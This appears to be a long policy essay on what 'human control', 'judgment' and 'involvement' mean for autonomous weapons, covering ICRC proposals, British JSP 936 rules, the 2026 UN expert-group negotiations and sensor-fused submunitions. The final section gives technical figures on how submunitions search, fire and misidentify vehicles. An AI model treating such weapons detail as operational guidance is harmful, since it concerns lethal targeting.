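The ICRC also proposes two rules that do not follow from the word "control". One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed these rules as additions to the UN draft. The draft already required human judgment and control, and the ICRC wanted to keep that requirement and its accompanying practical measures. But the draft did not ban targeting people, and it no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature found in earlier versions. The ICRC still called the text "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but insisted that a final treaty would need both rules. It evidently did not think the control requirement already included them.

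Two imagined weapons show why. The first is a gun that guards a base and fires at anything shaped like a person, inside a fence that keeps civilians out. An operator watches it and has ten seconds to stop each shot, which gives the operator direct control. Commanders can also largely predict and limit what the gun will do. The ICRC would still ban it, because it targets people. The second is a drone with no radio link that searches an empty stretch of sea for the radar signals of warships. Nobody has direct control over it after launch, but it complies with both target rules.

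The law on landmines already makes this kind of distinction. A mine explodes when something sets it off, usually with nobody watching. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, although people may have no more control over an anti-vehicle mine once they have laid it.

The ICRC gives several reasons for treating people differently. Whether the law protects a person can depend on intentions and can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may not. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless, but there is no agreed way to show surrender, and some states treat a white flag as surrender while others treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle might look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. If an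 army used such weapons on a large scale, they might kill everyone who tried to surrender, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The ICRC's other reasons include the risk that police might use these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and the risk that criminals and armed groups might obtain them. It also objects on ethical grounds because it believes autonomous weapons effectively leave "life-and-death decisions to machines", in the words of a paper from June 2026.

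The ICRC listed that concern separately from the legal ones. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on the ICRC-hosted Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a specific ban on December 3, 2026.

Some of these reasons concern control over effects. A commander who cannot know whether the next person in front of the sensor will be surrendering cannot limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. In most battles, a rule about effects might therefore forbid the weapon anyway. But the ICRC's legal claim is only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. A ban in all circumstances would also cover the unusual situation where the risk was small. The case for a ban that broad depends on the ethical objection, the danger that the weapons will spread, and the advantage of a clear rule.

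The restriction to military objectives by nature has the narrower purpose of excluding objects that are lawful targets only because of how an army uses them. A tank is a military objective wherever it is, but in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. If a commander activates a drone while the soldiers are on board, the drone may hit the bus after they have left. A drone that looks for utility trucks used by enemy soldiers may also hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

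Under this rule, the valley drone could hunt tanks but not ordinary trucks, even trucks carrying ammunition. If reconnaissance shows that only army trucks will use the valley road that night, the commander can predict fairly well what the drone will hit, but the rule still forbids the attack. The rule prevents some lawful strikes so that commanders don't rely on such predictions.

The ICRC argues that both rules match current practice, because militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. It also warns that militaries are starting to use them against more kinds of target, which will weaken this argument over time. A treaty could attach either rule to "human judgment" or "human involvement" just as easily as to "human control".

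### Russia's "human control"

Governments that disagree about much else in this debate use the phrase "human control". Russia said in 2018 that it did "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine", according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. Britain, whose policy now refers to "involvement", promised the same year that its weapons would always be under human control. In 2022 a group of 70 states called for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", a phrase the ICRC quotes.

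Russia repeated its support in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW review conference. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records its delegate calling human control an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL. But the delegate said states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves, and saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions or restrictions. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. It wanted negotiations on a new protocol, partly to avoid many differing national interpretations.

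Russia's position leaves each government about as much freedom as the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon, but without the directive's rules on testing and senior review. One government could require an operator to approve every shot, another could require only that a commander choose the search area before launch, and both could say that their weapons were under human control. The ICRC means something much more specific by "human control". When Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", the organisation already had a list of limits in mind.

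## "Human involvement": the British standard

British policy still contains the 2018 promise of human control. The newer phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", describes how people are supposed to achieve that control. The British standard therefore depends on how little involvement the Ministry of Defence will accept as enough for control.

### The 2022 wording and the 2024 rules

The June 2022 policy statement from the UK Ministry of Defence does not rule out AI in weapons. It accepts "the setting of a system's operational parameters", as well as live supervision, as a form of context-appropriate human involvement. For the drone that hunts tanks in a valley, those parameters would include the target profile, the edges of the valley and the thirty-minute limit. An annex on lethal autonomous weapons adds that the involvement must be "meaningful" and continue throughout the system's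 lifecycle. The statement also calls it essential that people can exercise "human judgement" over what AI systems do. The ministry uses the terms judgment, control and involvement in the same document and does not treat them as competing standards.

The statement did not explain how to tell whether a weapon had enough human involvement. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would elaborate on the phrase so that officers knew which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). In June 2023 a witness told a Lords committee that the work of establishing what the phrase meant had "yet to be done" (UK Parliament transcript).

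The UK Ministry of Defence gave more detail in November 2024 in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), its rulebook for military AI, known as JSP 936. A footnote requires involvement that achieves "meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system". This is close to what the Red Cross means by control over effects, and it makes the British standard more demanding than the word "involvement" suggests.

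JSP 936 also sets tasks for meeting the standard. For every agreed context of use, someone must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. If the context changes, officials must re-examine how people exert control, so an army that had approved the drone for open desert could not move it to a town without that review. Teams must put bounds on the system's behaviour, which may limit where it works, for how long or what it does. If a system in service goes outside acceptable bounds, the armed forces must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

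An ethical risk rating determines who must approve a system. The highest risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers, while the lowest can be approved within the branch that wants the system. AI used to apply force gets "special attention", but who approves it still depends on the rating. American policy instead sends every autonomous weapon that attacks people with lethal force to senior officials. The British rating also measures the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended, so a weapon could avoid senior scrutiny if its safeguards were judged too optimistically.

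The rules have gaps. The cover note describes them as an "aiming point", and teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The rules also cover only AI, so a munition with a simple heat sensor and fixed rules might fall outside JSP 936, although the 2022 requirement, read literally, covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets. Outsiders cannot check how officials are supposed to rate the risks, because the toolkit for doing so is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide to the ministry's AI principles.

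### Whether the standard changed in 2025 or 2026

The 2024 text of JSP 936 is the latest confirmed version, although the ministry promised to review it at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how well its organisations were putting responsible AI into practice, still relied on the existing policy. In October 2026 a Foreign Office minister, asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, listed UN, NATO and other initiatives without mentioning human involvement (UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026)). A British statement at the UN the month before dealt with judgment and measures of control.

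The amount of equipment the standard might cover is growing faster than the guidance. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) put planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They also described new military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States and urged the government to add safeguards such as mandatory testing.

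### What counts as involvement, and when

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gives the clearest definition of human involvement. People are involved when they exercise judgement to "influence, direct or limit" an AI system's behaviour and its effects. They must have the authority to do so and suitable qualifications and experience.

Britain defines involvement as a kind of judgment. An operator who approved every alert without looking would not be involved under this definition, because pressing the button takes no judgment. As written, this test is stricter than asking whether a person was in the loop.

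The British definition allows many more people to supply the judgement than the American standard, which is about commanders and operators. It counts decisions in many parts of the Ministry of Defence and outside it, which would include those of a contractor's engineers. It also counts decisions at every stage. Before an attack, people write policy, test the weapon and train its operators. During use, they choose targets, set parameters, monitor the weapon and coordinate it with other forces in the area. Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the system.

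Human involvement after an attack cannot protect anyone from that attack, though it may prevent the next mistake. Involvement beforehand can do more, since a tester who rejects a target profile because it also matches tractors may save more civilians than an operator watching a blurred video. But when many people were involved at some stage, it can be easy to miss that none of them considered the specific place and time of the attack.

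Ministers have avoided promising direct control. In 2023 an MP asked James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, to agree that weapons should always be under "direct human control" and never operate autonomously. He answered that they must have context-appropriate human involvement, Forces News reported.

### Why Britain set no minimum for all systems

The government argues that the right type and timing of human involvement depend on the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risk that it will misbehave. In its reply, the government gives the examples of a fight at sea and a high-speed air defence system, which might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. The 2022 statement adds that constant live supervision could constrain performance unnecessarily.

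Controls may vary, but the government treats lawful and ethical use of a weapon as an "immutable" requirement. However, the law already requires lawful use, and nobody can inspect the result of an attack before it happens. A minimum level of human involvement would be useful because officials could check it in advance.

The argument works against a single minimum level of human involvement for every system, but not against separate minimums for different kinds of system. Britain could, for example, require a commander to look at recent reconnaissance before releasing any weapon that searches for targets on land, and set a different rule for ships' defences. The government's reasons do not explain why it could not do this.

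### The older definition of an autonomous system

Britain once defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the question of human involvement hardly arose. Army Technology, in its account of an earlier Lords inquiry into AI, reported that the older definition required such a weapon to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". That definition classed a system that followed programmed rules as automated.

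A good officer ordered to stop the enemy crossing a river before dawn understands the purpose of the order and may decide to destroy a bridge, block a road or bluff. The old British definition of an autonomous weapon required this kind of understanding. A drone that compares heat and shape with a stored profile does not need it, so under that definition the drone was automated, however many targets it selected by itself. So was a ship's gun that shot down missiles without waiting for an order. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told the Lords committee on AI in weapons that the definition seemed to cover only future systems.

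This made it easy for Britain to promise not to develop autonomous weapons, since the promise did not affect existing ones. One witness to the same committee proposed instead defining autonomous weapons by what they do, and accepted that this definition covered some air defences on warships and even mines, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Britain operates the Phalanx, an automatic air defence gun, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

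JSP 936 keeps part of the old definition. Its working description of an autonomous system no longer mentions understanding, and requires only that the system can act on "high-level goal-setting" by people and choose among courses of action. But it still distinguishes such systems from automated ones that perform only pre-programmed actions, so a simple target-seeking munition may still not count as autonomous. This matters less than it used to, because the requirement for human involvement applies whether or not Britain calls a weapon autonomous.

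### The Lords' criticism and the government's reply

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. According to its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the report supported the government's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". The committee was surprised that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and argued that this made it harder to set policy or take part fully in international talks. It accepted that a minimum level of human involvement would be difficult to set, because it depends heavily on the system, the operators' training, and where and for how long they use it, but still wanted the ministry to set one, from design to deployment.

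The committee proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. It also objected to the secrecy around the policy. The government had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee did not find this to be the case. The ministry's own panel of ethics advisers took no part in writing the 2022 policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

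In February 2024 the government agreed that people must keep meaningful control and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It accepted that it had more to do on transparency and promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes. But it refused to adopt a definition because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called a threat to British defence interests. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it, so a ban could cover a weapon that its users never allowed to act autonomously.

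The objection about controls is reasonable. Many drones have several settings, and a definition based on capability treats every setting like the most autonomous one. The fear of a ban is less convincing, since the United States has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 without banning any. Britain did have a particular reason to worry, which the reply does not state explicitly. Ministers had already said that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons and promised not to develop any. Under the committee's definition, that promise would have ruled out the valley drone.

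Britain's promise not to have "fully autonomous" weapons means much less without a definition of the term. The 2022 annex appears to use it for weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. On that reading, Britain has promised not to have weapons that fail its own standard, and the ministry decides which ones fail. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, was still unconvinced by the refusal to define the term when the Lords debated the report in April 2024 (Parallel Parliament (2024)).

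### Whether a target profile set months earlier is enough

If engineers load the profile of one model of tank into a drone in March and the army uses the drone in September, the March decision counts as human involvement. Qualified people used their judgement to limit what the drone would attack, and the 2022 statement accepts setting parameters as a form of control. The British texts set no maximum time between that decision and the strike.

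Normally, a commander would still choose the valley, check it for civilians and order the launch in September. To find the lower limit of human involvement, we can suppose instead that in March the engineers also fix a search area and connect the drone to a network that launches it whenever a distant camera detects a heavy vehicle. In September a camera detects one, and the drone takes off and destroys a tank without anyone having made a decision about the attack since March.

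Where in a network people make decisions is a practical question, even though the example is imaginary. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its forces, as RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes.

The networked drone meets the British definition of involvement, but it probably fails the requirement in JSP 936 for control over its effects, because in March the engineers could not know whether families would be fleeing along the same road in September. If the search area were a sealed military zone that civilians could not enter, the ministry could argue that the March limits were enough, and the published texts do not clearly contradict this. So the word "involvement" sets almost no minimum for the human role, though the requirement for meaningful control and international humanitarian law each set one.

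Under the American standard, the engineers' work would not substitute for a commander's judgment. The same settings might be acceptable if a commander had chosen them in March, though the weapon would normally still need senior review.

A rule of direct control would prohibit the networked drone, because nobody approved the strike or could stop it. Control over effects would also prohibit it almost everywhere, because nobody in March could reliably assess every strike that six months of traffic on a road might trigger. If a commander instead launched the drone in September into a valley that reconnaissance had just shown to be empty, the profile from March would not rule out using it under the American or British standard, or under control over effects.

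### What would fail

The British policy, JSP 936, does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the Ministry of Defence holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers could make a given concept comply by changing the weapon or the wider system around it.

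A drone would still fail as designed if it rewrote its own target profile during a campaign with no bounds on what it could add, because nobody could say beforehand what it would attack. A weapon would also fail if no identifiable person was accountable for its use, or if its users understood it too poorly to set sensible limits. Most of these faults have remedies, such as locking the profile or training the users. If no remedy worked, the ministry would have to keep the weapon out of service.

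The involvement standard does not rule out a weapon just because it lacks a radio link or targets people. A drone that hunted soldiers would still face the ministry's risk assessment and a legal review, either of which might stop it.

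## What changing the words was thought to change at the UN in 2026

In 2026, governments that prefer different terms for the human role had to agree on one text. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE) works by consensus, so any of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could block a phrase. Delegates therefore had to explain what they thought each phrase would oblige them to do. Their explanations are the most direct evidence of whether the choice of words matters, though a delegate who wants to remove a phrase has a reason to exaggerate what it requires.

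The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists drafts from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026, followed by the final report. Much of the argument over control took place on September 1, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced the UN transcripts, so quotations from them may contain small errors.

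### The December 2025 draft

As of December 18, 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. This phrase combines terms from all three standards: "context-appropriate" is used in British policy, "judgement" in American policy, and "control" by the Red Cross.

States "should" ensure this judgement and control through measures that included:

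- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- making sure that those responsible for its use can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out by itself;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
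- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself, or both;
- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricting it to military objects.

Most of these measures concern control over effects, and none requires a person to approve or watch each strike. The drone that hunts tanks in a valley for thirty minutes without a radio link could satisfy the deactivation measure by disabling itself.

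The draft also contained no figures. A commander who released a drone over a whole province for two days would have limited its duration and area, however loosely. In September, the ICRC noted that the measures set no maximum area or time, to reassure states that found them too rigid.

### From "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment"

By September the main sentence no longer contained "context-appropriate", and context had its own paragraph. Norway said the July draft had made clear that human judgment and control did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then proposed a version that reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment".

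In the old phrase, "human judgment and control", "human" naturally describes both nouns, but in the new one it describes only the judgment. The change moved the wording further from what some delegations had first wanted. Belgium recalled that the old phrase was already a compromise for states that had begun by asking for "meaningful human control".

Israel supported the change. It argued that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, though Israel accepted that other readings were possible. In its view, people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, none of which requires anyone to supervise the attack.

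Britain also supported the change, because it saw control as the means of carrying out a judgment. The law requires people to judge, for example, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Armed forces then carry out that judgment through "measures of control" over people and machines. An order to hold fire would control people, while a boundary in a drone's software would control the machine. Britain warned that focusing on one person's responsibility at a single moment could leave out important controls from the rest of the weapon's life. This fits British policy, which counts decisions at every stage as human involvement.

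Norway was reluctant to separate "human" from "control", because automation already lets armies hand over tasks that people used to do. It wanted the text to make clear that people interpret the law and that they can direct and limit the weapon in line with their judgments. Pakistan argued that a text with "human judgment" but "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine might control itself. It pointed out that people set the search area, duration and target profile, and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Pakistan also wanted judgment to come first, because judgment determines what the law requires and control makes it effective.

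Pakistan's worry was reasonable. At the same session, Finland said that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack at any point. Suppose the valley drone has software that breaks off an attack if its camera detects a bus. Britain could call that software a measure of control. Pakistan could accept the software too, but would insist that the control belonged to the people who built it and chose to rely on it. They would describe the drone differently but might still agree on whether an army could use it.

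The ICRC, the organisation most closely associated with "human control", did not object to the new order. It told the meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. In the ICRC's view, this follows from the existing legal requirement that users anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

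Sri Lanka went further and argued for real-time control. It called the chair's phrase "directly or indirectly" a loophole that would let machines attack without live supervision. Requiring real-time control would exclude the valley drone whichever noun came first in the text.

Several other states' preferred words were only loosely tied to the rules they preferred. China wanted human control at the centre of the text but also wanted to delete the limits on scale, duration and area, which provide much of the control over effects. Denmark used the British term, "human involvement", and said it could be flexible about the wording if the text reflected the need for some human involvement. Despite its objections, Norway was willing to accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs preserved what it meant by human control.

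### Whether people must be able to act on their judgment

The rest of the chair's sentence was harder to settle. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of an attack that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

Israel thought this condition was too demanding because a person might have to make a separate determination for every use, which Israel said the law does not require. It proposed requiring only that the weapon's use comply with IHL, however people achieved this.

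The difference would matter for the networked drone that engineers set up in March and that destroys a tank in September without further human decision. The chair's wording would require someone to have assessed the effects of the attack, while Israel's would leave this to the existing rules on precautions, which might require it.

Norway and Pakistan thought the condition demanded too little. Norway read it as suggesting that a decision before activation was always enough. Such a decision would sometimes be enough, but Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which Norway took to mean that people must reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination could replace control, because a government could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no way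 to restrain the weapon afterwards.

Ireland had proposed a stronger sentence. As Singapore quoted it, people would have to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment", and to do so "throughout the operation of the system". According to Pakistan, the proposal stated plainly that this did not imply constant direct human control. Panama and Colombia were ready to support it, Ecuador saw merit in it, and Denmark called it particularly promising.

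Singapore replied that the proposal seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict autonomy and be impossible in practice, for example in air defence. Finland also suspected that the proposal would require an operator to be able to intervene at any moment. It pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack, and wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system" if the group adopted the sentence.

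Norway tried to save the proposal by amending it and interpreting it more narrowly. Under Norway's interpretation, if the law requires someone to make a judgment at a particular time, that person must be able to apply the judgment to the weapon at that time. People would not have to supervise a weapon continuously, and a missile in its last second of flight would not have to be recallable unless the law still required a decision then.

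If people must always be able to intervene, the valley drone fails because it has no radio link. On Norway's interpretation, the answer depends on whether anyone will need to reassess the attack during the thirty minutes. If a bus enters the valley, the commander should reconsider the attack but cannot stop it. Software that recognises buses would help, but it could only carry out a judgment someone had made in advance. A drone without a radio link would therefore be easiest to justify in a closed area on a very short mission, where people could be confident that nothing relevant would change.

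The United States offered a compromise. It acknowledged the concern that a long time might pass between a person's judgment and the weapon's effects, and proposed that, "to the extent feasible", armies should be able to call off, pause or redirect an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. Under that wording, an army could still use the unrecallable drone if no means of intervening was feasible.

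Pakistan thought its disagreement with the United States was smaller than it looked, but it identified a remaining difference between acting with care and having the capacity to act. If giving effect to a judgment only means acting with care, a diligent commander has met the requirement whatever the weapon can do. But without a radio link, even a careful commander lacks the capacity to act on a judgment once the drone has left.

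Of the proposals that attracted broad interest that day, Ireland's could have done the most to change which weapons an army may have. The reversed phrase, by contrast, could describe the same drone with or without a radio link.

### Requirements or examples

Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details that varied by case. Israel proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it presented the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, which let each government keep its own interpretation.

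The chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements but kept the broader phrase "scale of operation". Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway thought requiring a new authorization after a certain number of engagements would help keep the results in line with the commander's intentions. Under such a rule, a drone that had destroyed two tanks might need permission before attacking a third.

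The draft prohibited unsupervised changes to a mission but let any human authorize a change. Belgium objected that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer far from the fighting, and wanted the person operating the system to decide. Israel opposed requiring human authorization at all, because a weapon might lawfully update itself within limits that people had already set. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that violated IHL.

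The United States made some measures weaker and others stronger. It resisted a requirement to deactivate weapons "in a timely manner", because IHL sets no general time limit on their operation. Borrowing from the CCW's rules on mines, it preferred deactivation, where feasible, once a weapon no longer served its military purpose. It also objected that being able to limit a weapon's effects was not enough, because the law requires people to actually limit them. In its view, three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. People must carry out all three, though feasibility affects how thoroughly they can do so. The United States was therefore willing to support some firm requirements, even though it prefers the word "judgment".

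### The report adopted in September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus in a session dated September 4 that ended early on September 5. Delegates had moved discussion of the control paragraphs from the recorded debate to informal evening meetings.

The report kept the reversed phrase. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". According to the United Nations transcript, he said it also specified how people exercise them and set out related measures. Neither his summary nor the account by Human Rights Watch mentions a duty to retain the capacity to act on a judgment, so neither indicates that Ireland's stronger wording remained.

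Governments and campaigners soon described the result differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on September 4, before the adoption, that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase. It also understood the rule on mission changes to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorized. Human Rights Watch described the report as affirming that the law requires "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back before "control".

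Much material was also cut in the final days. On September 3 the chair deleted a paragraph that discouraged states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties.

Human Rights Watch reported that the final text also lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blamed the cuts on certain states, including Russia and the United States. Some of these cuts came very late, as the September 3 draft still contained safeguards on reliability, which Armenia welcomed. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

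The deletions affect control more than the new word order does. Engineers decide during design whether a weapon will have a radio link, and commanders can hardly limit a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. The report still addressed predictability. In den Bosch said that it required people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

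The report is less clear about how much law it covers beyond international humanitarian law (IHL). Human Rights Watch said the text had narrowed from all international law to IHL alone, whereas the chair referred to the law "applicable in armed conflict". Norway had earlier read similar American wording as including human rights law where it applies in war.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

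The report also contains an agreed characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes its main sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The characterization covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life as the result, without its operator intervening.

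The important word is "capable", because In den Bosch explained that only what a weapon can do matters, not the purpose of its design or its primary function. The American directive, by comparison, classifies some weapons by their intended use. Britain rejected a definition based on capability in 2024, but two years later it joined a consensus on a characterization based on capability. That text leaves future understandings open and does not itself ban anything.

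The characterization also mentions a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch put on record that this means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Limiting a weapon to a category within which it chooses its own targets does not take it outside the characterization. For example, six tanks seen at a bridge are a specific group, while any tank in the valley is a category. The Pentagon draws its line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in almost the same place.

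An earlier draft had apparently narrowed the exception by adding "the moment of engagement" to what people must determine. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that the essential question was who chose the target, because a person had already made the critical judgment by the time of engagement. The chair's later explanation also depends on who determined the group.

Some cases remain difficult, such as a drone that can hunt any tank but whose commander sends it after six particular ones. The emphasis on capability suggests that it is an autonomous weapon, but the explanation of a specific group suggests that it is not. The explanation also doesn't settle what happens if the six tanks scatter before the drone arrives.

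Another problem is which parts of a network count as part of an autonomous weapon. The earlier wording, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper, referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari's later post takes to mean parts that a weapon needs to operate. The new wording, "operating together", may cover much looser arrangements, in which one sensor finds a target, a distant computer confirms it and whichever weapon is available attacks. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it. On a broad reading, a distant camera that launches a networked drone would be part of the autonomous weapon, and governments might have to include it in a legal review.

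### The November mandate

The report recommended that states at the CCW's review conference in November endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. Austria argued that another round of discussions would not settle the remaining issues and that states should negotiate a protocol based on the elements. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

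The conference ended before dawn on November 21. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that Russian objections defeated a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted states to negotiate one within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

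The expert group will continue drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The conference left it to the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Türkiye had already said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. If the group keeps working by consensus, one such objection will be enough to block a recommendation to make the text binding.

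## Sensor-fused submunitions under the three standards

Militaries bought weapons that find their own targets long before governments began arguing over these terms. The American CBU-97 bomb went into production in 1992, and the CBU-105 is the same bomb with a guidance kit. Both bombs, like the European artillery shells SMArt 155 and BONUS, release submunitions that each search for a vehicle. The search covers a small area and lasts only seconds, but nobody can stop it.

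### From release to strike

A gun crew or pilot aims the shell or bomb at an area. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how the shell or bomb then opens at a set height and releases submunitions, which spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. The sensors measure heat and, in some models, radar signals or the shape of objects. If the readings match the target profile, the warhead explodes and turns a metal dish into a slug, which hits the vehicle from above, where its armour is usually weakest. If nothing matches, the submunition should destroy itself.

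BONUS, a Swedish-French shell, releases two submunitions. *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson, 2002) states that each starts searching at a height of 175 metres, falls at 45 metres per second and covers a circle about 200 metres across, or 32,000 square metres. The search therefore takes just under four seconds. Later versions also measure an object's shape with a laser and ignore anything too high, too low or too wide.

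The German SMArt 155 also releases two submunitions. *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich, 2008) reports that each scans about 35,000 square metres, starting from a height of 150 metres, and fires the first time it detects a match. If it finds no target, its warhead still fires once it is less than 20 metres from the ground, according to Rheinmetall's *SMArt155 sensor-fused artillery ammunition assures high-accuracy engagement of land and coastal targets* (2018).

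The CBU-105 is much larger. It drops ten canisters on parachutes, and each canister releases four submunitions called Skeets, 40 in all. A Skeet that finds no target should destroy itself after eight seconds or at about 15 metres above the ground.

The sensors make mistakes. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), published by the Geneva demining centre GICHD, described weapons of this kind as having only a "limited ability to differentiate between military and civilian vehicles". Jenzen-Jones considers recent models better at this. In a test of 25 BONUS submunitions that Gerhardsson reported, 19 detected a target and 16 hit one. Of the remaining six, three destroyed themselves and three gave false alarms. The warhead fires as soon as the sensor reports a target, so a false alarm makes it fire at something that is not a target. The test used an early version of BONUS, which lacked the laser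 that measures shape.

### How many civilian vehicles a search exposes

A commander can estimate the danger to civilian traffic before firing. The expected number of civilian vehicles under one search is their density multiplied by the area searched. Assume that a stretch of countryside has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. One BONUS submunition searches 32,000 square metres, or 0.032 square kilometres:

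2 × 0.032 = 0.064

About one search in sixteen would therefore have a civilian vehicle beneath it.

A real attack involves more than one search. In Gerhardsson's simulations for sandy desert, an even chance of destroying 30% of the targets required 6 to 12 shells. Twelve shells carry 24 submunitions, which raises the expected number of exposures to about 1.5. If the search areas overlap, this figure counts some vehicles more than once, which is reasonable because each submunition that scans a car has its own chance of mistaking it for a tank.

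If a busy road runs through the middle of the circle, with a vehicle every 40 metres in each direction, the 200 metres of road inside the circle hold ten vehicles, more than 150 times the earlier figure. The average for the whole district might still be two vehicles per square kilometre if most of its traffic is on that one road. Moving tanks often use roads too, so the average can be most misleading where an army most wants to fire.

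An exposed civilian vehicle will not necessarily be hit. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the sensor has a 5% chance of mistaking any given civilian vehicle for a tank, and that no real tank is there to draw the shot. The chance that one submunition fires at a civilian vehicle is then about 0.3% in the countryside and about 40% on the busy road.

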